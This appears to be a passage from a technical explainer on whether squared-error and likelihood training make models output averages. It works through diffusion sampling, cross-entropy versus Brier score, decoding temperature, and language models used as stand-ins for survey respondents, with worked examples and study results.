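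*Hyper-DP3* (2026) calls this mode-averaging and warns that it can make robot arms behave unsafely. The risk arises when nothing in the robot's input predicts which way the demonstrators went. If they always went left when a person stood on the right, and the camera shows the person, the network can learn which way to turn.

*Diffusion Policy* (2023) replaces the direct output with a process that refines random numbers into actions, so different starting numbers can lead to a left or right turn. The method generates a whole sequence of actions at once, which helps because a robot that drew a new direction at every instant could alternate between left and right and still hit the pillar. *GR-VIP* (2026) applies the idea to forward and turning speeds. Its controller blends each new plan with the previous one to keep the motion smooth, but this would bring the average back if one plan went left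 and the next went right.

### Averaging the meanings of words

Developers do not normally train language models with squared error, but Dinh and Vo (2026) tested this in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*. They used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a method that works well for images. One network turns the hidden part of an input into an embedding, and another predicts this embedding from the visible part, with squared error as the loss. If the hidden word in "The soup needs more ___" could be "salt", "time" or "cream", the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the three embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. That average may not correspond to any sensible word.

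Dinh and Vo trained an image JEPA on 100,000 pictures and a text JEPA on 100,000 sentences. After about 9,300 steps, the possible embeddings for a hidden piece of text varied about twice as much as those for a hidden piece of an image. The text model's training then became unstable, and its embeddings of different texts became nearly alike. In a separate test with 3 million training sentences, the text JEPA's embeddings separated positive from negative film reviews with 50.0% accuracy, no better than chance. BERT, an older model that learns by assigning a probability to every word that could fill a gap, reached 81.9%.

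Averaging accounts for only part of this failure. A JEPA's targets come from a network that also changes during training, so the network can lower the loss by giving every text the same embedding. Fixed outcomes such as incomes or temperatures can't be made identical in this way. Still, results from a related method called BYOL support Dinh and Vo's view that missing words cause the failure. BYOL scored 50.2% on the film reviews when its training hid words, but 61.8% when it replaced them with plausible alternatives.

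Like BERT, chatbots give "salt" and "cream" separate probabilities and then pick one, so they never have to output a point between the two. Dinh and Vo conclude that language training should preserve several plausible completions, and they do not rule out predictive methods that do so.

### How diffusion models get varied samples from averages

GraphCast and GenCast both train on squared error, but only GraphCast outputs a blurry average. GenCast outputs sharp, varied forecasts because its network predicts something different and its program uses the prediction differently.

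To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise of a known strength $s$ to a real example $x_0$ and have the network predict the noise from the result, $x=x_0+s\varepsilon$. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) gives the same loss for robot actions. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the original, because subtracting $s\varepsilon$ from $x$ gives $x_0$. The ideal network therefore learns $E[x_0|x]$, the average of all the originals that could have produced $x$, which is a blur when $x$ is a very noisy picture.

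A diffusion model does not output this blur. It uses the average to work out which way to move, through a result called Tweedie's formula. Let $p_s(x)$ be the probability density of the noisy values, which is the density of the data smoothed by a normal curve of width $s$:

$$p_s(x)=\int p(x_0)\,N(x;x_0,s^2)\,dx_0.$$

At the point $x$, the slope of the normal curve around $x_0$ is its height times $(x_0-x)/s^2$. Averaging over the possible originals gives

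$$p_s'(x)=p_s(x)\,\frac{E[x_0|x]-x}{s^2},$$

and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

$$E[x_0|x]=x+s^2\,\frac{d}{dx}\log p_s(x).$$

The derivative on the right, called the score, points from $x$ towards values that are more common at that noise level. A network that has learned the conditional mean at every point and noise level therefore contains enough information to reconstruct the whole distribution.

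To generate something new, the program starts with pure noise and removes it a little at a time. Write $D$ for the network's current estimate of $E[x_0|x]$. In a simple version, lowering the noise from $s$ to $s'$ moves $x$ to

$$x'=D+\frac{s'}{s}(x-D).$$

The program then computes a new average from $x'$ and repeats the step. GenCast takes 20 such steps for every 12 hours it forecasts, using a more accurate formula and adding some fresh noise as it goes.

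The smallest useful example has only two data points, +1 and −1, which are equally common. Given a noisy value $x$, Bayes' rule makes +1 more likely than −1 by a factor of

$$\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-(x+1)^2/2s^2}}=e^{2x/s^2}.$$

The conditional mean is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which simplifies to

$$E[x_0|x]=\tanh(x/s^2).$$

When the noise is strong, $x$ contains little information about the original, and the output is a blend near 0. As the noise falls, the output moves close to +1 for almost any positive $x$ and close to −1 for almost any negative $x$. The table shows a run that starts at $x=2$ with $s=4$ and halves the noise at each step.

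| Noise $s$ | Current value $x$ | Network's average $\tanh(x/s^2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Removing the remaining noise takes $x$ to +1. A run that starts at −2 mirrors this one and ends at −1, so random starting points produce each answer half the time. If the program instead removed all the noise in one step from $s=4$, it would output 0.12, which is close to the overall average and matches neither data point. The number of steps therefore determines whether the same network, trained on squared error, outputs an average or a realistic sample.

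The method also reproduces unequal proportions. If 90% of the data are at +1, the ideal average becomes $\tanh(x/s^2+\tfrac12\log 9)$, which at high noise is about 0.8, the mean of the data. With many small steps, paths from different starting points never cross, so the lowest 10% of starting points end at −1 and the rest at +1. Squared error does not by itself make a diffusion model's outputs less varied than its data, though real networks only approximate the ideal average, and guidance or reward tuning can later narrow an image generator's range.

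### Why realism costs accuracy

Random draws match the variety of real outcomes, but they have a larger squared error than conditional means. Blau and Michaeli turned this conflict into a curve, the perception–distortion tradeoff. For each permitted level of average error $D$, they ask how close the distribution of outputs $\hat X$ can come to the distribution of real data $X$:

$$P(D)=\min_{\hat X}\ d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D.$$

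Here $\Delta$ measures the error of one output and $d$ measures the distance between the two distributions. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains that the curve can't slope upwards because a stricter limit on error leaves fewer methods to choose from, so the best achievable realism stays the same or gets worse.

The two-point data give an exact curve. Suppose a system has no information about whether the answer is +1 or −1, and outputs $+a$ or $-a$ at random. Its average squared error is $1+a^2$. If $d$ is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, the outputs are $1-a$ away from the data, and no other method does better at that error. The curve is therefore

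$$P(D)=1-\sqrt{D-1}\qquad\text{for } 1\le D\le 2.$$

Always answering 0 gives the lowest error and the largest distance, both equal to 1. Allowing 1% more error reduces the distance by a tenth, and allowing 25% more halves it. Blau and Michaeli prove that, under general conditions, the curve is steepest at the low-error end, so a system that is already very accurate must lose a lot of realism for a small further gain in accuracy. They find some tradeoff for every error measure, though it tends to be milder for measures that compare what images depict instead of their individual pixels. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) covers the tradeoff for compressed files, where file size is a third quantity to balance.

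With an ensemble, a forecaster can decide after training whether to average the forecasts or examine them separately. Averaging GenCast's 50 forecasts is the way to minimize squared error, and Price and colleagues found that this average was at least as accurate as the average of ECMWF's ensemble on 96% of the quantities they tested. The forecaster can also look at the 50 forecasts one by one to see whether a cyclone could hit the town. GraphCast's single forecast can't be used this way, because averaging has already removed the separate storms.

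## Does likelihood training narrow what a language model says?

A language model resembles GenCast more than GraphCast, because it samples its output instead of returning an average. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) objects to the common description of a model as predicting the "next best word", because the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and choosing one is a separate decision. Likelihood training could therefore narrow a model's answers only if it pushed those probabilities away from the true ones.

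### The loss is lowest at the true proportions

Suppose that people finish a sentence with oak 60% of the time, pine 30% and birch 10%. Write these true proportions as $p_i$ and the model's probabilities as $q_i$. The cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i p_i\log q_i \;=\; -\sum_i p_i\log p_i \;+\; \sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The first part is the entropy of people's answers, which the model cannot change. The second is the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$. Since $\log t\le t-1$ for any positive $t$,

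$$\sum_i p_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\;\le\;\sum_i p_i\Big(\frac{q_i}{p_i}-1\Big)=\sum_i q_i-\sum_i p_i=0,$$

so the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The true conditional distribution is the unique minimum.

With natural logarithms, the loss in the example is 0.90 if the model matches people exactly. Sharpening the probabilities to 78%, 20% and 2% raises it to 1.02, and making the three words equally likely raises it to 1.10. The loss is infinite if the model gives a probability of 0 to any word that people sometimes write, because $-\log 0$ is infinite. This happens if the model gives oak a probability of 1, and also if it drops only birch.

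For the two people with the same known facts who earn \$20,000 and \$60,000, a model trained by likelihood on such records does best by giving each figure a probability of one half. At temperature 1 it outputs each figure half the time and never outputs their mean, \$40,000. Its outputs therefore keep the standard deviation of \$20,000 that predicting the conditional mean would remove. Sampling a whole text one token at a time likewise gives an exact draw from the model's distribution over complete texts, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities.

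### Squared error on words has the same minimum

It would be wrong to conclude that cross-entropy preserves variety and squared error destroys it. Represent each word by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else, so that oak is (1, 0, 0), pine is (0, 1, 0) and birch is (0, 0, 1). The average of people's answers is then (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). For one-hot vectors, the conditional mean is the conditional distribution, and a network trained with squared error learns the same probabilities as one trained with cross-entropy:

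$$E\Big[\sum_i(q_i-\delta_i)^2\Big]=\sum_i(q_i-p_i)^2+1-\sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the one-hot vector of the word that a person wrote. Only the first term depends on the model. The remainder is the chance that two people give different answers, which is 0.54 here.

Statisticians call this loss the Brier score, and it works in practice. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained translation and summarisation models with it, then used it instead of cross-entropy to fine-tune two LLaMA models on 52,000 example answers. They report substantially better generated text. Developers normally use cross-entropy because it requires only the probability of the text that occurred. The Brier score also requires the probabilities of all the alternatives, which is feasible for one token but not for every possible text, so Shao and colleagues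 applied it token by token.

Squared error does lose information when the targets are embeddings. Suppose oak, pine and birch have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, 0 and +1. A prediction split evenly between oak and birch has an average embedding of 0, and so does a prediction that is certain of pine. Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, point out that this ambiguity is normal when the number of words in the vocabulary exceeds the number of embedding dimensions by more than one. They kept the squared error but replaced the embedding targets with one-hot vectors.

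The choice of loss therefore matters less than how the system uses the predicted probabilities. A program that draws words in the proportions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) preserves the variety in people's word choices, but one that always outputs the most probable word removes it, whichever loss was used to train the network.

### Can finitely many parameters hold human variety?

Xie and Xie give a different reason to expect narrowing. They argue that people vary without limit, while a model has a finite number of parameters. The model must therefore treat similar situations as the same, which discards the differences between individuals and pulls the output towards the average. On this view, the parameters set an upper bound on variance that is well below the variance in real life.

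The first half of the argument is right, but the conclusion does not follow for a system that samples its outputs. A normal distribution has only two parameters but can be arbitrarily wide. A network can make all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary equally likely just by giving them the same score. It needs capacity instead to predict which answers are likely in each situation.

Suppose a town has equal numbers of nurses, who earn \$50,000 or \$70,000, and surgeons, who earn \$250,000 or \$350,000, with each figure equally common. A model too small to distinguish the two jobs gets its lowest cross-entropy by assigning a 25% probability to each of the four incomes for everyone. Its outputs have exactly the right distribution across the town, but for nurses they vary far too much, and half of them are surgeons' incomes. A system with the same limitation that outputs means would predict \$180,000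 for everyone. So Xie and Xie's conclusion fits a conditional-mean predictor, but they describe training as making the model's distribution approximate the observed one.

Variety does use up capacity, as Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, show. They analysed the last layer of a language model, which turns an embedding of the context into token probabilities. If each context has $k$ equally likely continuations, the layer must store $k$ associations per context, and these interfere with one another. The number of contexts it can store is roughly proportional to

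$$\frac{hd}{k},$$

where $h$ is the length of the embedding and $d$ the size of the vocabulary. A layer with room for 1,000 contexts that each have one continuation has room for only about 100 with ten each. Representing every possible set of $k$ continuations exactly also requires an embedding at least $2k$ long.

Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in chatbots, on text in which each word depended only on the previous two, so they knew the true probabilities. The models fit these probabilities less well when a context had more possible continuations. They consistently gave some probability to words that never occur in that context, which made their output more random than the real text. This is the opposite of the error Xie and Xie predict. Among larger models, OLMo-2 1B also matched OLMo-2 13B less well where many continuations were plausible. This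 supports the link between ambiguity and error, but the comparison uses the 13B model's probabilities in place of the true ones.

The loss can rise more when a model nearly rules out a real word than when it puts some probability on nonsense words, which helps explain the leakage. If a word occurs 1% of the time and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the average loss rises by about 0.08. Putting 3% of the probability on nonsense words raises it by only 0.03. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes this as hedging, in which a model that cannot identify exactly which words are impossible keeps some probability on all of them. *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (2019) finds the same behaviour in image models. Likelihood measures how much probability falls outside the training data but not where it goes, so a limited model covers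 all the common types of picture but also generates unrealistic ones.

Comparisons with people confirm that language models match human word choices imperfectly, but they do not show whether the models' choices vary too little. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used 2,687 unfinished passages, with about 40 people supplying the next word for each. It measured the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Two separate groups of people differed by 0.42 on average, GPT-2 and people by 0.64, and the much larger BLOOM and people by 0.61. ChatGPT, which had also been through RLHF, differed most from people, at 0.76. GPT-2 matched people least well where their own answers varied most. These are old models, and the measure does not distinguish too little variety from too much or from a preference for the wrong words.

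### Small errors accumulate in long texts

A model trains on human text but generates from its own earlier output, so one odd token can lead to more. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models from four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the entropy of each model's choices at each step with its average loss on the human continuation. The two should be equal if the model's uncertainty is right. But entropy rose as the text went on, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly.

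Larger models did little better on prose. Cao and colleagues explain this with rare words. If the $r$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, the chance of generating a word that appeared only once among $m$ training words falls in proportion to

$$m^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

For prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely reduces the error. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33. The measured exponents for model size were similar, at about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. Even with an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

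This extra randomness is mostly incoherence, so it isn't a useful source of diversity. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that likelihood training inherently narrows output. Instruction tuning lowered the same models' entropy, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little.

### Does more data bring the right diversity?

Skobelev and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to test whether the narrowing persists as a model sees more examples. Their analysis imagines training the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample from the target population. Let $q$ be the distribution that one run produces, and let the bias $b$ be the average of $q$ over runs minus the true $p$. With $C(p)=\sum_i p_i^2$ for the chance that two answers coincide, the expected gap between model and target is

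$$E[C(q)]-C(p)=\underbrace{\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(q_i)}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{2\sum_i p_i b_i}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

A positive gap means too little diversity. Variance and squared bias can only increase it, while alignment can have either sign.

Sampling variance alone can narrow a model's answers. Suppose two answers are equally common, and a learner sees two examples and copies their frequencies. Half the time both examples are the same, and the learner then always gives that answer. On average, two of its answers match 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two people's answers, even though the learner has no bias towards either answer. With $N$ examples the gap is $(1-C(p))/N$, where $C(p)$ is the probability that two people's answers match, so 100 examples reduce the gap from 0.25 to 0.005.

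Alignment is negative when the model gives too little probability to the common answers. Suppose people answer A 90% of the time and B 10%, so two people's answers match with probability 0.82. A model that started at 50–50 and has only reached 70–30 is too diverse because it has not finished learning, and two of its answers match with probability 0.58. The squared bias is 0.08 and the alignment is −0.32, which add up to the gap, 0.58 − 0.82 = −0.24.

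To measure the three terms, Skobelev and colleagues invented two languages with known probabilities. For each language, they trained 100 small GPT models at each of 100 sample sizes. The models for one language started from random settings. Alignment was negative at every sample size. It made the output too diverse at the smallest size, but at most sizes variance and squared bias outweighed it, and the models repeated themselves too often. The models for the other language were first trained to favour 32 common tokens. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, tokens sampled from these models matched each other about 4.5 times as often as tokens sampled from the language itself. Training on finite data can therefore make output too diverse or too narrow, although in these experiments it usually made it too narrow. The models trained from random settings could represent their language exactly, so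 that experiment does not test Xie and Xie's argument about parameters.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The KL divergence is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value. An excess of 0.01 limits the gap in diversity to 0.1, and the gap must go to zero as the excess does, so a model close to its minimum loss cannot have badly wrong diversity.

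This guarantee is very weak for long texts, because the excess adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a text of 100 tokens has a total excess of 1, and the bound then allows two probabilities to differ by up to 1, which is true of any two probabilities. Even when the allowed difference is small, the ratio between the probabilities can be large. If a request has 1,000 equally good answers, two people give the same answer with probability 0.001, and a difference of 0.1 would allow the model to repeat itself about 100 times as often. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that, in the worst case, a low cross-entropy may barely control entropy over long texts.

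A model can still do well when the guarantee is weak. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that likelihood training can give good coverage even when cross-entropy is too large to guarantee anything. Good coverage means that the model does not make the answers in its data far too unlikely. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the data exactly.

### Fine-tuning on surveys and code

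The experiments on human data used four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters each. In the survey experiments, each prompt described a demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question from the US General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) or the American National Election Studies (ANES). Skobelev and colleagues read each option's probability directly from the model and compared these probabilities with the answers of at least 60 real people in that group.

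For code, the researchers asked for Python programs that solve contest problems and compared them with contestants' successful submissions. Programs almost never match exactly, so they measured how many changes it takes to turn the structure of one program into that of another. The table gives median collision ratios, where 1 is the human level and higher values mean less diversity than that.

| Model | GSS, WVS, ANES before | GSS, WVS, ANES after | Code before | Code after |
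|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11, 2.42, 2.05 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28, 2.92, 2.53 | 1.01, 1.01, 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99, 1.04, 1.10 | 0.99, 1.02, 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61, 2.02, 1.77 | 1.00, 1.01, 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The "after" figures for surveys are based on between 1.5 and 4.7 million answers, but about 3,000 were enough to bring every median within 10% of the human level. Fine-tuning on very small samples could make the match worse. Qwen3.5-2B began at the human level on the GSS, but a little fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 before more data brought it back down.

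A model could have a ratio of 1 and still give wrong answers, if it concentrated on the wrong option as much as people do on the right one. In this experiment the answers improved too, and the median share of probability on the wrong options fell from between 32% and 76% to between 6% and 11%. The ratios also stayed close to 1, at 1.03 to 1.08, when the models were compared with people whose answers were not used in training. The researchers held out people but not questions, so the experiment does not show that a model would have the right diversity on questions it was not trained on.

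The code results are weaker evidence that models can start out too diverse. The comparison includes only programs that Python could parse, which excluded 57% of Qwen3.5-2B's outputs and 86% of Qwen3.5-4B's before fine-tuning. Only the larger Qwen model reasons step by step by default, and the researchers did not record all the generation settings. Still, every median moved closer to 1, including the two that started below 1, which is hard to explain if likelihood training always narrows what a model says.

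### How decoding narrows the output

Even when the network's probabilities are right, the program that draws the words may change them first. Xie and Xie list low temperature, top-p and top-k among the factors that amplify the loss of variance. In the tree example, a temperature of 0.5 changes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The table compares this with other settings, using the original probabilities as the target.

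| Setting | Oak | Pine | Birch | Chance that two answers coincide | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Top-k of 2, or top-p of 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p of 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Always the most probable word | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 |

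The effect compounds over a text. If ten independent choices each have these probabilities, the most likely sequence appears in 0.6% of texts at temperature 1 and in 8.6% at temperature 0.5. Two texts are also about 32 times as likely to be identical at the lower temperature.

Developers accept this because plain sampling from an imperfect model picks implausible tokens too often. In Aboulalaâ's example, a model puts 3% of its probability on such tokens. A 500-token text would then contain about 15 of them, and each can spoil the text after it. Top-k removes these tokens crudely, since a fixed k keeps bad options after "The capital of France is" and may discard good ones after "The story begins with". Top-p keeps fewer options when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and more when it is spread out.

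*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* treats these cuts as a correction for the model's hedging. If a cut removed only the tokens that people would never write, it would bring the output closer to the human distribution. In practice, the cuts also remove some good answers. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature of base models from 1 to as little as 0.8, entropy fell towards the right level, but the loss on human text rose. They prove that a procedure could correct the entropy without raising the loss by predicting how random the rest of the text would become after each candidate token. This procedure is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every token and position.

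Decoding cannot explain the narrow survey answers in Skobelev and colleagues' experiment. They took the probabilities directly from the network, without temperature changes or truncation, and three of the four models still had ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before further training. Some earlier stage of training had concentrated the probabilities, and further likelihood training on human answers spread them out again.

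## Do language models answer surveys like conditional-mean predictors?

Some social scientists use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They describe a real person to the model, ask it a survey question, and compare its answer with the person's. These comparisons provide the best evidence for the squared-loss explanation. Survey answers are often numbers, so they can be averaged, and the models' answers usually vary less from person to person than real answers do.

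### More information, more spread

When Xie and Xie asked ChatGPT to predict people's incomes, its predictions varied more as they gave it more facts about each person, as a conditional-mean predictor's would. Even when those facts included past incomes, the predictions varied less than the real incomes. But a careful economist guessing from the same facts would produce the same pattern, because the task was to predict.

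In their other test, Xie and Xie had ChatGPT regenerate 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from one of four inputs: the paper's subject, its title, a summary of the abstract, or the full abstract, which it had to refine. They then measured how similar the embeddings of the results were. The less information ChatGPT had, the more alike its abstracts were, and only the full abstract brought their diversity close to that of the originals.

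Given only the subject, a system that picked a random real abstract on that subject would have matched the diversity of the originals. ChatGPT did not, so it was not sampling in anything like this way. But the test doesn't show whether it wrote something like an average abstract or the most typical one. When the prompt included the full abstract, most of the variety was already in the prompt.

### Less spread, in the same places

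In Powdthavee's study of life satisfaction in 66 countries and territories, all six models understated its spread. Within income groups, five of them understated the standard deviation by 53% to 60%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash understated it by 24%.

The variation in the models' predictions still followed roughly the same pattern across income groups as in real people's answers. Life satisfaction varies more among poor people than among richer ones. To compare this pattern despite the compression, Powdthavee divided each income group's standard deviation by the average standard deviation for the same source. Among real people, the poorest of ten groups varied 45% more than average and the seventh group 15% less, compared with 58% more and 17% less for Claude Sonnet 5. The match was weaker for the richest group, where Claude's predictions varied 22% more than its average and real people's answers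 varied about as much as average.

In an experiment with 2,000 of the profiles, giving the same person a higher income raised Claude's prediction but did not make the predictions steadily less varied. Removing income from the profiles left Claude's income pattern almost unchanged, so most of it must come from other facts, such as employment and material hardship. Linear regressions trained on the survey also compressed the spread and kept much of the income pattern. In these respects the language models behaved like ordinary best-guess predictors.

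However, all six models received the same profiles, and each profile has only one correct conditional mean. Six good conditional-mean predictors would therefore have about the same spread, but Gemini's predictions varied almost twice as much as GPT-5.6 Luna's. Settings may explain some of the gap, since Powdthavee switched off reasoning for three models, including GPT, and left Gemini on its default. He also collected only one answer per profile, so random variation could have added an unknown amount to the spread.

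Language models reproduce other patterns in human answers less well. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) studied how answers to 193 World Values Survey questions correlate across ten demographic groups. They prompted a small model, phi-3, to answer as a member of each group, and compared it with OpinionGPT, a set of models fine-tuned on Reddit posts by such groups. OpinionGPT came closer to the real distribution of answers to individual questions, but neither method reproduced the human correlations between questions. Williams and colleagues calculated these correlations from group averages, which conditional means and random draws would both preserve, so lost individual variation can't explain the failure.

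### Language models beside squared-error predictors

A low SD ratio shows compression, but telling a mean from a draw also requires knowing how well the outputs match individual people's answers. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) reports both measures for four language models and four statistical predictors, using a 2024 Eurobarometer survey of attitudes to AI in the European Union. Each language model received 19 facts about a person and answered the survey's questions on scales from 1 to 4. The statistical predictors used the same facts, but they also learned from other respondents' answers and were tuned to minimise squared error.

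The researchers averaged the answers into three indexes. General covers AI's impact on society, the economy and quality of life. Effects covers AI's usefulness at work. Use covers specific practices, such as selecting job applicants or monitoring workers. General had 10,935 respondents, and the other two had 12,583.

The statistical predictors' SD ratios were between 0.45 and 0.55, close to their correlations with the real answers (0.46 to 0.54), as expected from the theory. The language models' SD ratios ranged from 0.38 to 1.33.

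The slope of real answers on predicted ones, which D'Ecclesiis and colleagues do not calculate, is their reported correlation divided by their SD ratio. It should be 1 for a conditional mean and $R^2$ for a random draw. The table applies this calculation to the General index. Its first two rows describe ideal systems that extract as much information from the profiles as the random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees. The last column is the correlation between two sets of answers from the same system about the same people.

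| System | SD ratio | Correlation with real answers | Slope | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal conditional mean | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| Ideal random draw | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.09 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.75 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.90–0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.90–0.94 |
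| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.33 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.97 |

The random forest's slope of 1.09 means its predictions were slightly too close together. GPT's slope of 0.44 means when its answers for two people differed by one point, their real answers differed by only 0.44 points on average.

Claude came closest to a conditional mean, especially on the Use index, where its SD ratio was 0.38, its correlation 0.36 and its slope 0.96. A predictor that averaged correctly but used less of the information in the profiles would show the same pattern. But Claude's Use scores were also 0.26 points too low on average, which made its squared error about the same as if it had given everyone the true average score. On the General and Effects indices, its slopes were 0.75 and 0.65, so its answers varied more than their accuracy justified.

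GPT and Gemini look at first like something between a mean and a draw. A system would land there if it output the correct conditional mean $m$ plus random noise of variance $v$. Two runs of such a system would have only $m$ in common, and so would an output and the person's real answer. It follows that

$$\text{slope}=\text{correlation between runs}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)+v}.$$

For GPT, both figures should then be about 0.44. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues reran three of the models at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0, and GPT's new General scores correlated with the old ones at 0.94 and 0.90. GPT gave each person nearly the same score every time, so very little of the spread in its scores was random. The differences between people's scores were about twice as large as they should have been.

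Gemini and Grok also combine a low slope with stable answers, so none of these three models resembles a conditional mean or a random draw. The SD ratio alone would not have shown this. On the Effects index, Grok's ratio of 0.97 looks almost perfect, but its scores were 0.42 points too low on average, and its runs correlated at 0.94 to 0.95.

The study's main runs used a temperature of 0.5, which could make the answers look less random than they are. This probably matters little, because GPT's standard deviation on General only rose from 0.49 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.51 at 1.0.

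Averaging several answers into an index is a more serious concern. Suppose a model draws its answer to each of the five General questions from the correct distribution, but independently of its other answers. A real person who is unusually positive on one question tends to be positive on the others, so their deviation survives averaging, while most of the model's noise cancels out. If we estimate the correlations between questions from the study's diagnostics, such a model would have an SD ratio of about 0.74 and a slope of about 0.49. Gemini's figures are 0.78 and 0.50, so by these measures it could be drawing each answer correctly but independently. However, the runs of such a model would correlate at only 0.49, while Gemini's correlated at 0.90 or more.

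The language models exaggerated some differences between groups, as well as differences between people. Conditional means and random draws would both reproduce the real gaps between group averages. On the General index, the spread between education groups was 1.06 times the real one for Claude, 1.49 for Gemini, 1.80 for GPT and 3.36 for Grok, compared with 0.90 for the random forest. But all four language models understated the differences between age groups on the Use index.

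The models' answers also depended on different facts from real people's answers. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues removed one fact at a time from a statistical predictor and measured how much worse its predictions became. Trouble paying bills was the least useful of 18 facts for predicting real people's General scores, but ranked sixth or seventh for predicting each language model's scores. Exposure to AI at work ranked second for real people and between seventh and twelfth for the models. Squared error does not explain why a model would link money troubles to someone's view of AI.

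### "Predict this person" or "answer as this person"?

Some of the compression may come from the prompts. Powdthavee asks for each person's most likely answer, which, taken literally, means the most common answer among people with the same profile. Answering this way usually produces too little spread. A single best guess is also a sensible response to Xie and Xie's income question. Compressed answers to these prompts are therefore weak evidence that training has removed a model's ability to produce varied ones.

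D'Ecclesiis and colleagues used a prompt closer to role-play. They began it with "You simulate opinions of real individuals" and then addressed the model as the person in the interview. Their models' answers mostly had higher SD ratios than those in Powdthavee's study, but the models, questions and profiles also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. A cleaner test would give the same model both instructions with the same profiles and collect many answers for each combination of instruction and profile. If the instruction alone caused the reduced variation, role-play answers for one profile should vary as much as the answers of real people who share that profile.

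Role-play prompts have not so far made models' answers vary as much as people's do. GPT, Gemini and Grok gave very stable scores under the Eurobarometer prompt, and Suchecki and Florès got only 12% of the human variation when they asked about one profile repeatedly. Models can fail to answer randomly even when explicitly asked to.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by telling it to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When the percentages were swapped, it switched to B, so the instruction affected its answers, but it did not sample from the stated distribution. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it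 chose 37 in 52% of calls.

Raising the temperature within the permitted range can't repair this. For some of the distributions, the network's score for its favourite answer was about 14 higher than for the runner-up. Dividing scores by the temperature $\tau$ makes the ratio of the two probabilities $e^{14/\tau}$. A 70–30 split needs a ratio of 7 to 3, so

$$\tau=\frac{14}{\log(7/3)}\approx 17,$$

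while OpenAI's maximum setting is 2.

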